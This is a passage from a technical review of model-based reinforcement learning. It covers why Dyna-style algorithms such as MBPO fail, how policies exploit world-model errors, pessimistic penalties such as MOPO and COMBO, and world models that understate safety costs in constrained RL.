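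A simpler experiment isolates the cause. The agent moved around a plane, the model was exact, and rollouts stopped after 10 steps although a full episode lasted 30. Performance rose at first. Then the policy began to move toward states on which the critic had not been trained, and eventually it headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned normally.

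They could do that only because they knew the correct values. For practical use, they propose training several critics and using the lowest estimate as the target. The critics' estimates tend to differ for states they weren't trained on, so the lowest is usually cautious there. With the true simulator, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

### MBPO on two sets of tasks

The best-documented failure with one-step rollouts involves MBPO, which trains on short simulated rollouts from real states. MBPO's reputation comes from its results on OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test tasks that includes several simulated robots. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran it on six Gym tasks and on fifteen tasks from another standard collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. The two collections use the same physics engine and have similar robots. For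 comparison, they ran Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which is MBPO without the synthetic transitions. All of MBPO's rollouts were one step long, so errors could not compound.

MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. With the same settings, it never did better than a random policy on six of the fifteen Control Suite tasks, although SAC quickly made progress on them. A follow-up paper by the same researchers reports seven failures: three tasks with a humanoid, two with a four-legged robot and two with a one-legged hopper. On the other tasks, MBPO was slower than SAC or about as fast. Another Dyna-style algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, failed in the same way on six Control Suite tasks but learned well without its synthetic rollouts.

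By default, 95 per cent of each MBPO batch is synthetic. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil varied this share on two tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, in which the robot must stand up and stay up. The more synthetic data they used, the worse the final policy became. On humanoid-stand, even a small share severely degraded the policy.

The learned model was clearly part of the problem. Its error was measured as a percentage of the size of the true outcome, using transitions from the replay buffer on which it had trained. The error ended well below 25 per cent on the six Gym tasks, but above 100 per cent on the hopper tasks and above 25 per cent on the other failed tasks. A search over 441 training runs tested 174 combinations of settings, such as the size of the model and how often it retrains. Some combinations reduced the model's error, but none led to a consistently good policy.

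The critic's estimates were badly wrong too. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.99 the discounted rewards from any state add up to between 0 and 100. MBPO's critic gave values near zero on some failed tasks and around minus 100 million on others. On the four-legged robot, it overestimated instead.

### What a perfect model did not fix

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, as Sims and colleagues had done in the offline setting. They changed the simulator so it could restart from any state in the replay buffer, which made every synthetic transition correct.

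They tried this on six Control Suite tasks, some where MBPO had failed and some where it had shown promise. MBPO now learned on the tasks where it had previously made no progress, and the underestimation was much less severe. But on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. False transitions had evidently caused the total failures, but correcting them did not restore the advantage MBPO had in Gym.

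Another possible cause of the gap was the *replay ratio*, the number of training updates an agent makes for each real step. A high replay ratio lets an agent learn more from scarce data, but repeated training on the same data can make the critic's estimates diverge. It can also leave a network less able to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The paper's text gives a replay ratio of 20 for MBPO and 1 for SAC, but its list of settings gives 20 for both, so it is unclear how much of the gap the replay ratio could explain.

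To test for loss of plasticity, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reset the policy and critic to random weights every 20,000 steps but kept the replay buffer. With these resets, MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on the two tasks with the four-legged robot. It also learned something on humanoid-walk, but did no better than a random policy on the other failed tasks. Resets also improved SAC, which then beat MBPO on most tasks. Resetting the world model made no difference. Layer normalisation, a technique that helps keep a critic's outputs within bounds, reduced the extreme estimates but did not close the performance gap between MBPO and SAC.

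They asked whether the performance gap was fundamental or whether modern techniques could fix it, and answered "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested only two algorithms and a limited set of remedies. They also acknowledge that DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts, does extremely well on the Control Suite. Their results show that success on one set of tasks is a poor guide to whether a Dyna-style algorithm will work on a similar set.

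### Two faults in the learned model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later found a fix, described in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025). They trained SAC on humanoid-stand and on a Gym walking task where MBPO does well, then gradually fed the recorded transitions to MBPO's world model, as though the agent were collecting them. This let them study the world model without a failing policy spoiling its training data.

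On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the real rewards were much higher. This happened because MBPO's networks predict the change in state and the reward together and minimise one combined error, and MBPO rescales the networks' inputs to a common range but not their targets. If some state variables change by tens of units per step while the reward stays between 0 and 1, a network can reduce the combined error far more by improving its state predictions than its reward predictions.

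Suppose 95 per cent of the data is synthetic and an agent really earns 0.8 per step, which gives a discounted return of 80 with γ at 0.99. If the synthetic transitions all have a reward of zero, the average reward in a batch is 0.04, and the critic's estimate falls towards 4. The data then does little to teach the critic to rate standing above falling over. Rewards near zero cannot by themselves explain estimates of minus 100 million, so something else in training, probably bootstrapping, must have amplified the error.

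Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled each target by its mean and spread in the replay buffer and converted the predictions back. The predicted rewards became accurate, the critic's estimates rose, and MBPO made its first progress on humanoid-stand, though it still did worse than SAC.

The other fault was that MBPO's model predicted the difference between the next state and the current one, which is known as residual prediction. Many world models do this, and it is usually sensible because most things change little from one moment to the next. But each of MBPO's networks predicts a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges were much wider on humanoid-stand than on the Gym walking task. MBPO draws its synthetic transitions from these ranges, so the data was noisy. Predicting the next state directly made the ranges much narrower.

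Across the seven failed tasks, rescaling the targets alone gave modest gains, and direct prediction alone gave almost none. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven, all with the humanoid or the four-legged robot, and did as well as before on the six Gym tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the repaired algorithm Fixing That Free Lunch, or FTFL. The earlier tuning had failed because none of the settings in those 441 runs changed the scale or form of the model's targets.

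The repair did not work on the two hopper tasks. The hopper's state includes a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks represent such jumps poorly because they predict a single bell curve for each variable. With the sensor removed, the repaired algorithm matched SAC on hopper-stand but still did worse than SAC on hopper-hop, so some other problem remains on that task.

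Discarding uncertain predictions does not always prevent these failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO that filter synthetic transitions this way. M2AC keeps the half on which its networks agree most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, the algorithm from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejects any transition whose uncertainty is above a threshold. On humanoid-stand, neither did better than a random policy until it received the same repair. A likely reason is that networks trained on the same badly scaled targets can all predict a reward near zero, so their agreement is not good evidence that they are right. The test covered only one task, with one-step rollouts and without exhaustive tuning, so it does not show that such filters are useless elsewhere.

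### What the repair leaves unexplained

FTFL convincingly explains the total failures with the humanoid and the four-legged robot. The learned model had specific faults, and removing them restored learning. This result is also strong evidence against the earlier view that the gap was fundamental.

The faults that FTFL repairs cannot explain the result with the perfect model. That simulator has neither fault, since it predicts every reward and next state correctly, yet MBPO failed to beat SAC consistently on four of six tasks. The follow-up paper did not repeat that test. Strangely, a repaired but imperfect model seems to help MBPO more than a perfect one. This may be partly because the two sets of tasks differ. The perfect-model test included hopper tasks, on which even the repaired algorithm fails, and some tasks that were never among the seven failures.

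The result was also a surprise because researchers had assumed that Dyna-style algorithms would benefit from a perfect model. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) considered this trivial and left those algorithms out of their study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*. They studied a different use of world models, in which the agent simulates a few steps ahead to compute a better target for the critic. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, this gave only small gains, and simulating more than about five steps rarely helped.

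In principle they are right, because a perfect simulator provides unlimited real experience. But MBPO as tested takes only one simulated step from a state the agent has already visited, then relies on the critic for the value of the resulting state. Even when the simulator predicts that state correctly, the critic may not have learned its value. This resembles the edge-of-reach problem and could explain part of the result. The problem should be milder here, though, because the agent is still acting in the environment and can visit the states it overrates. Sims and colleagues studied only agents with fixed data and left this case to future work.

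### When synthetic data corrects the critic

Untrained values can cause errors even without a world model. The replay buffer records the actions that older policies took, but the critic's target depends on the value of the action that the current policy would take in the next state. The buffer may have no example of that action. The policy makes this worse by favouring actions whose values the critic overestimates.

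Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *MAD-TD*, using a Control Suite task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. They returned the simulator to stored states, took the current policy's action in each, and compared the critic's estimates with the actual outcomes. The critic's errors were larger for these actions than for stored transitions held out from training. Its overestimates also grew as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16. All the training transitions in this experiment were real.

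To correct the early overestimates, MAD-TD replaces 5 per cent of each batch with synthetic data, which consists of one-step predictions of what would happen if the current policy acted in a stored state. The overestimates disappeared on the dog and humanoid tasks, which are among the hardest in the Control Suite. On the dog tasks, raising the replay ratio improved performance or left it unchanged, whereas without the synthetic data it led to stagnation or decline.

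The benefit depended on which actions the model simulated. When Voelcker and colleagues used random actions instead of the policy's own, performance dropped to roughly the level without synthetic data. They also tested *Synthetic Experience Replay*, which generates whole transitions resembling those in the buffer. It learned almost nothing on most of the hard tasks, and wherever it failed, its value estimates quickly diverged. Adding more transitions like those already in the buffer was evidently not enough.

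These results seem to contradict the sweep on humanoid-stand, where even a small share of synthetic data severely hurt MBPO's performance. The difference probably lies in the world model. MAD-TD's model predicts a learned summary of the state and is trained partly on whether its predictions lead to the right value estimates. When Voelcker and colleagues made the model smaller, performance fell steadily, although even quite small models still helped somewhat. Keeping the share of synthetic data small therefore doesn't protect against a bad model, but a small share from a good model can make the critic more accurate than training on real data alone.

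Raising the share of simulated transitions well beyond 5 per cent brought no significant improvement, and large shares made the agents perform worse. Voelcker and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had learned to exploit the model instead of solving the task.

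## Policies that exploit the generator's mistakes

A policy can score well in a world model because it is good or because the model overestimates it. *Model exploitation* means choosing a policy because the model ranks it above another that performs better in reality. As with the overrated actions in the maze, this can happen even if the model's errors are random, because the agent picks the policy that scores highest.

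### Why the best-looking policy is usually overrated

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 policies that all have the same true value. The world model's estimate for each has a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent adopts the policy with the highest estimate, which overstates the policy's value by the largest of the 100 errors, about 2.5 on average. With 10 policies the average overestimate is about 1.5, and with 10,000 it is nearly 3.9. Searching more policies therefore produces a larger overestimate.

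The agent loses nothing here because all the policies are equally good. But if one of the 100 is truly better than the rest by 1, the agent picks it only about 8 per cent of the time.

Selection also steers the agent towards the parts of the environment that the model predicts worst. Suppose all the true values are equal again, but 50 of the policies stay near the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 50 move away from it and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The policy with the highest estimated value almost always comes from the second group, and the model overestimates its value by nearly 7 on average.

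Real agents adjust the weights of a network instead of comparing a list of policies, but the effect is similar because each update favours behaviour with a higher predicted value. The effect is weaker than the example suggests if the model makes similar errors on similar policies. An error that raises every policy's estimated value by the same amount does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Running more simulated rollouts per policy does not fix the problem, since averaging removes the random variation between rollouts but not the model's errors.

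A single false reward can redirect an agent. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an agent playing a text adventure simulated by a language model. When the agent tried dancing in a closet, the simulator responded that dancing was impossible there but still added ten points to the score. The agent took this as evidence that silly actions earn points and tried singing next.

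### Fireballs that never form

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) includes a well-known early demonstration of model exploitation in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the agent dodges left and right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 recorded rollouts of a random policy. The model compresses each frame into 64 numbers, then predicts the next 64 and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that selects for longer survival.

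In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so that it disappeared. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber thought made such tricks easier to find.

Their remedy was to make the model more random. It predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the samples spread over that range. They trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

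| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives for 210 steps in the game. The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures were almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less.

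The result at a temperature of 0.10 is partly a different failure, because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have looked perfect, and the agent had nothing to exploit. The remedy is also hard to tune in practice. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing trained agents in the real game, which is impossible if the agent has to learn from recordings alone.

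### Models that reverse the ranking of two policies

A more accurate model should leave less to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether any imperfect model can be completely safe. Write J(A) for the real value of policy A and Ĵ(A) for its value in the model. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies A and B for which

J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A)

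This definition does not depend on the size of the prediction errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model mixes the true next-state probabilities with 30 per cent uniform noise. Its transition probabilities are wrong, but it ranks all the policies under comparison correctly, so it is not exploitable.

The main theorem applies to any set that includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities, provided the policies in the set differ in real value. A model must either rank the whole set exactly as the environment does, give every policy the same value, or reverse the order of at least one pair. It therefore cannot treat only some unequal policies as ties without also reversing a pair.

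The proof uses small changes to a policy, which alter both its real value and its simulated value. Unless the two values rise most steeply in exactly the same direction, some change will raise one and lower the other, and the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions match throughout a small region, they must match everywhere, and the two values then rank policies identically.

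The theorem does not show how much real value a reversal loses, or whether training will produce one. Suppose that raising two action probabilities by small amounts x and y changes the real value by x + y and the simulated value by x + 0.9y. Raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.0105 increases the simulated value by 0.00055 and reduces the real value by 0.0005. This model is exploitable, but the loss is tiny. An optimiser that follows the steepest slope of the simulated value would instead raise both probabilities, which also increases the real value.

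An agent cannot avoid reversals by considering only nearly optimal policies, because the theorem applies to sets of those too. But if every policy in the set is within some margin of the real optimum, a reversal cannot reduce the real return by more than that margin. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, so it does not cover most robots.

The definition follows work by Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) on reward hacking, where the error is in the agent's reward function rather than its world model. The same theorem holds for reward functions on large policy sets. But for a finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that turns some unequal policies into ties without reversing any pair, which is not guaranteed for world models.

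That difference is not evidence that choosing from a short list of policies is dangerous. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. However the environment moves between the states, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never earns any, and the third earns one in only one of the states. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three correctly, which is why the example has no coarse but safe model. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies are safe.

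### How far ahead a flawed model can be trusted

A relaxed version of the definition ignores small reversals. Two policies count only if A is better than B by more than ε in reality, while B is better than A by more than ε in the model. The paper combines this definition with Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma to find the longest horizon at which no such pair can exist:

H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

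Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ), and δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states. If δ is 1 per cent and the designer tolerates an ε of 1 (the most the agent can earn in one step), the horizon limit H is 11, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91. With γ at 0.99, the same tolerance would require a δ of about 0.01 per cent. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 in the first example.

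Even within the safe horizon, the loss can be up to 2ε, because the model may score B slightly above A when A is actually better by more than ε. The formula is also hard to apply because δ, like the errors in the simulation lemma, is a maximum over all states.

### Penalising transitions the model may have wrong

Most defences make the agent pessimistic about uncertain predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the penalised reward as r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty about the transition, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

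Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *MOPO* when this works in the offline setting. A policy's simulated return can exceed its real return only if the model predicts next states that are worth more than the real ones. If u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, a large enough λ subtracts at least as much as these errors can add. A policy's penalised return in the model is then never higher than its real return, so the agent cannot benefit from an overestimate.

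They also showed that the learned policy's real return is at least any other policy's real return minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty along that other policy's simulated rollouts. The model trained on transitions from the policy that collected the data, so its uncertainty along that policy's rollouts should be low. The learned policy should therefore do roughly as well as the data-collecting policy, or better.

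The theory can require a severe penalty. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99 if u measures misplaced probability. A transition with 1 per cent of its probability misplaced would then lose 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. Nobody knows a u that satisfies the assumption, so MOPO uses a substitute. Each network in an ensemble predicts how uncertain the next state is, and MOPO takes the largest of these estimates. The user tunes λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this substitute has no theoretical guarantee.

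Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets of simulated robots, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. It beat MBPO, the same algorithm without the penalty, on 11 of them. The exception was a hopping-robot dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, on which MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and imitating the recorded actions scored 112. MOPO also did poorly on some datasets collected by a single mediocre policy, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the recorded actions.

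MOPO's clearest success was on a task that required new behaviour. Given recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, the agent had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run, while MBPO scored 14. Some of these gains may come from the penalty keeping the policy away from states whose values the critic has never learned, rather than from avoiding false predictions. Sims and colleagues found this effect with another penalised algorithm.

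### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Many later methods estimate the uncertainty u by training an ensemble of networks on the same task from different starting weights and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The predictions should disagree more where data is scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) introduced RWM-U, which uses a penalty based on this disagreement to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

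Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the uncertainty estimates in the released RWM-U model of a four-legged robot. Over 100 simulated steps, the estimates ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but were much too small. Only 4.6 per cent of errors fell within them, compared with the roughly 68 per cent expected if they were correct standard deviations.

One reason is that RWM-U averages the five networks' predictions after each step and gives all of them that average as their next input, which keeps their errors from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within the spread rose to 33 per cent. The five networks also share most of their layers, which further limits how much their predictions can differ.

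For a penalty like MOPO's, single-step errors matter more than accumulated ones. In every ensemble Singh measured, the single-step errors were also larger than the spread implied. This may be fixable, since a larger penalty weight λ can correct a constant underestimate. Singh trained no policies and used one robot, one gait and ten 20-second recordings, so we can't tell from this test how much performance a policy would lose.

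The ranking can also fail. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error near the data of policies that performed the task, but only 0.03 when the agent acted at random. An agent looking for better behaviour often has to leave the data, and disagreement may then be a poor guide to error. Networks can also share a mistake, as in the uncertainty-aware variants that kept MBPO's faults. The penalty for a false transition is then small, and an agent that maximises penalised reward will favour the errors that the penalty misses.

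### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Because uncertainty estimates are unreliable, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoided them altogether. Their algorithm trains the critic on real and synthetic transitions, but adds a term that lowers the values of state-action pairs from simulated rollouts and raises the values of pairs from the real data. If the critic were a simple table, each update would set the value of a pair to

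Q = target − β (ρ − d) / m

Here ρ is how common the pair is in simulated rollouts, d is how common it is in the real data, and m is how common it is in the mixture the critic trains on. The constant β sets the strength of the adjustment. If a pair is equally common in the rollouts and the real data, its value does not change. If the mixture is half rollouts and half real data, the value of a pair that occurs only in rollouts falls by 2β. Bootstrapping then lowers the values of earlier actions that lead to that pair.

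The COMBO paper proves that the critic's estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound on the true value, apart from sampling error. COMBO scored best on 9 of 12 datasets from the same simulated-robot collection that MOPO used.

However, this adjustment depends only on how often a state-action pair occurs, so COMBO penalizes a correct prediction about an unfamiliar action as much as a false one. It also doesn't protect against model errors on pairs that are common in the data, such as MBPO's near-zero reward predictions on humanoid-stand.

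Any pessimistic method must set a limit on how far the agent may go from the data. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the trade-off for robot policies, where a strict threshold throws away useful simulated experience and a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model instead. A person would compare two simulated rollouts and choose the one that looks more physically realistic. The person should not judge which rollout is better at the task. In a maze, a rollout that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall might well win that comparison, and the label would then reinforce the exploit.

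RENEW used 1,600 comparisons to raise the share of correct transitions in a model of 10 by 10 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. A program with access to the true outcomes supplied the labels, so human judges might do worse. Comparisons also carry little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch without RENEW's targeted selection of rollouts, they needed around a million labels to match what a model learned from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW selects rollouts on which an ensemble of networks disagrees, so it can miss errors that the networks share.

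### Training the simulator against the policy

A standard world model is trained to minimise its average prediction error, so it can be accurate on almost every transition and still be wrong about the one that a policy learns to exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) instead treats training as a game between a simulator and an opposing policy. The policy is trained to maximise the gap between its real and simulated values, and the simulator is trained to minimise the largest gap that any policy can achieve.

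Finding the worst policy directly would be expensive. They show that it is enough to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the real environment, with the model's one-step error as the reward. The highest return in this problem, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the gap for any policy. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Train a separate network to estimate how far the simulator's predictions are from real outcomes.
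2. Train a policy to seek out the states and actions with the largest estimated errors.
3. Collect real transitions with that policy and use them to improve the simulator.

In the first test, the initial training data underrepresented difficult events such as a foot hitting the ground. Across five simulated environments, the method reduced error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On a pendulum task, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but accuracy in easy states dropped, which raised the average error over all states from 0.055 to 0.076.

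The second test measured how much this helps an agent. Dann and colleagues let each method collect a million real steps on four control tasks, then trained a new policy using only the finished simulator. Policies trained in their simulators came close to the best possible real performance on all four tasks, while those trained in a standard simulator failed on three. The standard method had collected its data with a policy that sought task reward, so the advantage may come mainly from better data rather than from how the simulator was trained.

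The guarantee requires that the training data cover everything a policy might do. If a policy visits some region 20 times as often as the data does, the bound is at least 20 times as loose. Dann and colleagues say the guarantee does not hold if the data omits the region entirely. Their algorithm fills the gaps by collecting more real transitions, which an offline agent cannot do. The algorithm also deliberately sends a policy to places where the model's predictions are worst, which may be unacceptable for a real vehicle or robot.

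### Convincing videos and poor decisions

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether convincing videos from a world model lead to good choices. The tasks included kicking a ball towards a goal line, moving a robot arm and pushing blocks across a table. The model generated a video of the outcome of each candidate action, and a planner used the videos to choose an action. The planner chose one action for the whole video, rather than choosing again at each step.

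Each choice was measured by its regret, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. On the simulated block-pushing task, a standard measure of how closely a video matches the real one was almost unrelated to regret among the decisions of any one model. The 22 per cent of decisions with the best-scoring videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

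The paper's own test, called a certificate, subtracts an allowance for error from the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over an alternative. The allowance grows with the model's measured error and with the difference in how well the training data covers the two options. The test does not depend on how the videos look. It accepted 22 per cent of decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

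The study also shows the selection effect. Kim and colleagues varied the share of training clips in which the robot did something other than its default action. When this share was 5 per cent, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When it was 0.5 per cent, the larger search did not help, and regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Considering more actions adds good candidates, but it also gives the model more chances to overrate a bad one.

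One experiment compared the full method, CURE, with several pessimistic rules. CURE uses the certificate to decide when to reweight the training data, generate more rollouts or collect new clips. At the 5 per cent level, averaged over four tasks, the unmodified model had a regret of 0.26. Subtracting a penalty for the spread of each action's rollouts did not improve on this, giving 0.28. A cautious estimate from ten world models reduced regret to 0.24, and CURE reduced it to 0.18.

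On the simulated block-pushing task, the certificate accepted only 4 per cent of decisions at the 0.5 per cent level, and reweighting the existing clips made no difference. Collecting 300 new real clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Choosing the actions uniformly at random cut it to 0.31, and collecting clips where the model was most uncertain cut it to 0.38.

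## Generated experience that understates danger

A policy can exploit a world model that understates harm just as it can exploit one that overstates reward, but in the first case the result may be an accident instead of a low score.

### Reward under a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward. At each step the environment returns a reward and a cost, for example a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_R among those whose expected total cost J_C stays within a limit d.

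In the usual method, the agent maximises J_R − β(J_C − d), where β, a Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty for cost and changes during training. It rises when the cost is above the limit d and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. If the limit is 5 collisions per episode and the agent averages 12, β keeps rising until the penalty for a collision outweighs the reward the agent gains by risking one.

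*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) brought this method into the Dreamer family. Its world model predicts cost as well as reward, and a second critic estimates future cost. In one version, the policy trains on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, and training also uses imagined cost to adjust the penalty weight. Training therefore enforces the cost limit inside the world model, and the real cost stays within that limit only if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

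In the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, simulated robots travel to a goal while avoiding obstacles, and collisions add to a penalty called cost. This version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3 per cent less cost, and its final cost was close to zero. The reward matters because a robot can also avoid collisions by staying where it starts. Changing the size of the world model's internal state, or the part of its training that reconstructs the camera image, strongly affected how far the agent could reduce cost.

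### Why a world model misses danger

Accidents are rare in most recorded data. If collisions make up one transition in a thousand, a world model that never predicts a collision is right 99.9 per cent of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a dataset can show a place many times but contain almost no data on what a particular action does there. A model can also lose a hazard when it compresses an image, because it may discard details that don't affect reward but matter for safety.

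Careful demonstrations can make this worse. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) varied the mix of safe and unsafe recordings that an offline agent learned from. Mostly safe recordings produced aggressive policies that earned high rewards but often exceeded the limit on safety violations, while mostly unsafe recordings produced overcautious policies. Cao, Xin and colleagues attribute both results to world models that predicted safety violations badly because their training data was unbalanced.

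Training then favours actions whose danger the model misses, just as it favours actions whose reward the model overrates. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give a minimal example with a cost limit of zero. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The training data contains no accidents, so the model predicts zero cost for both. The policy chooses the unsafe action however large the penalty weight β is, because β multiplies a predicted cost of zero. Even if every real accident raises β, the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action and β grows without limit.

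### The gap between imagined and real cost

Shmueli and Shperberg also worked out how far a policy's real cost can be from its imagined cost. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on imagined rollouts with 14 steps of predicted cost. Over those steps the gap is exactly

J_C − Ĵ_C = Σ γᵗ [ B_c(t) + γ B_V(t) ], for t = 0 to 13

B_c is the average amount by which the model underpredicts the cost of the current step. B_V is the average amount by which a wrong prediction of the next state makes it underestimate the cost still to come. For instance, a model that assigns the correct cost to a crash can still predict no cost if it wrongly predicts that a car will stop just short of a wall. Both averages are over states that the real system visits, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

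The formula leads to a bound. Let ε_c be the largest average cost error at any step, ε_P the largest average share of probability that the model gives to wrong next states, and c_max the range of possible costs per step. With γ = 0.99, the gap is at most

Δ = 13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P

The 13.1 is the discounted number of steps. As in the simulation lemma, transition errors count for more because they also affect later steps.

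A designer could use Δ as a safety margin. If a policy's imagined cost is at least Δ below the limit, its real cost is within the limit. With both errors at 0.01 and c_max at 1, the margin is 0.131 + 0.832, or about 0.96. One of the robot tasks in the paper has a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which is about 0.33 per 14-step rollout, so the designer could not certify even a policy with an imagined cost of zero. Once ε_P exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than the largest possible gap between imagined and real cost.

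The training logs do not give a useful value for ε_P, only an upper estimate (0.73 per agent on that robot task) that would be above zero even for a perfect model. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore compared imagined and real costs directly in 18 training runs on two tasks, and the model underpredicted the cost in 17 of them. With the standard version of CA-MAMBA, the shortfall averaged 33 per cent of the real cost in a StarCraft battle and 35 per cent on a simulated running robot, although the robot's three runs ranged from 4 to 68 per cent.

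In the StarCraft battle, the predicted cost of the current step was within 1 per cent of the real cost, but the predicted next states were consistently safer than the real ones. Testing the cost predictor on recorded states would have missed this problem.

### Setting the price from real costs

If the model underpredicts cost, a penalty weight based on imagined cost will tend to be too low. CA-MAMBA instead updates the weight from the real cost of each finished episode, while the policy still trains on imagined costs. With step size α, the average real cost over K updates can exceed the limit by at most (β_K − β₀)/(αK), where β₀ and β_K are the first and last weights. If the weight stops growing, the average excess therefore shrinks towards zero, however biased the model is. But the weight may never stop growing, as the two-action example shows.

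Shmueli and Shperberg compared several pricing rules in a battle of eight marines against eight. The cost is the number of allied units lost, plus the survivors if time runs out with enemies still alive. Without that last part, the agents could achieve zero cost by hiding. The limit was zero, and these are averages over three runs after 100,000 real steps:

| How the price is set | Final price | Cost | Battles won |
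|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

No rule met the limit, but the biased predictions were still useful. With a fixed penalty of 1, the cost fell by two thirds and the agents won more often. With a penalty of 5, they learned to avoid combat and ran out of time, which incurs the full cost of 8.

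The difference between setting the penalty weight from real costs and setting it from imagined costs is within the variation between runs here. It was larger on the running robot, whose cost is the time it spends above a speed limit. With a cost limit of 25, the final cost was 16.6 using real costs and 87.0 using imagined costs, though the imagined-cost runs varied widely. With a limit of 5, using real costs also failed, with a final cost of 18.2, while a fixed weight of 1 met the limit in all six runs. The learned weight had risen too slowly, so the model was not the only cause of the violations.

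### Accidents during training

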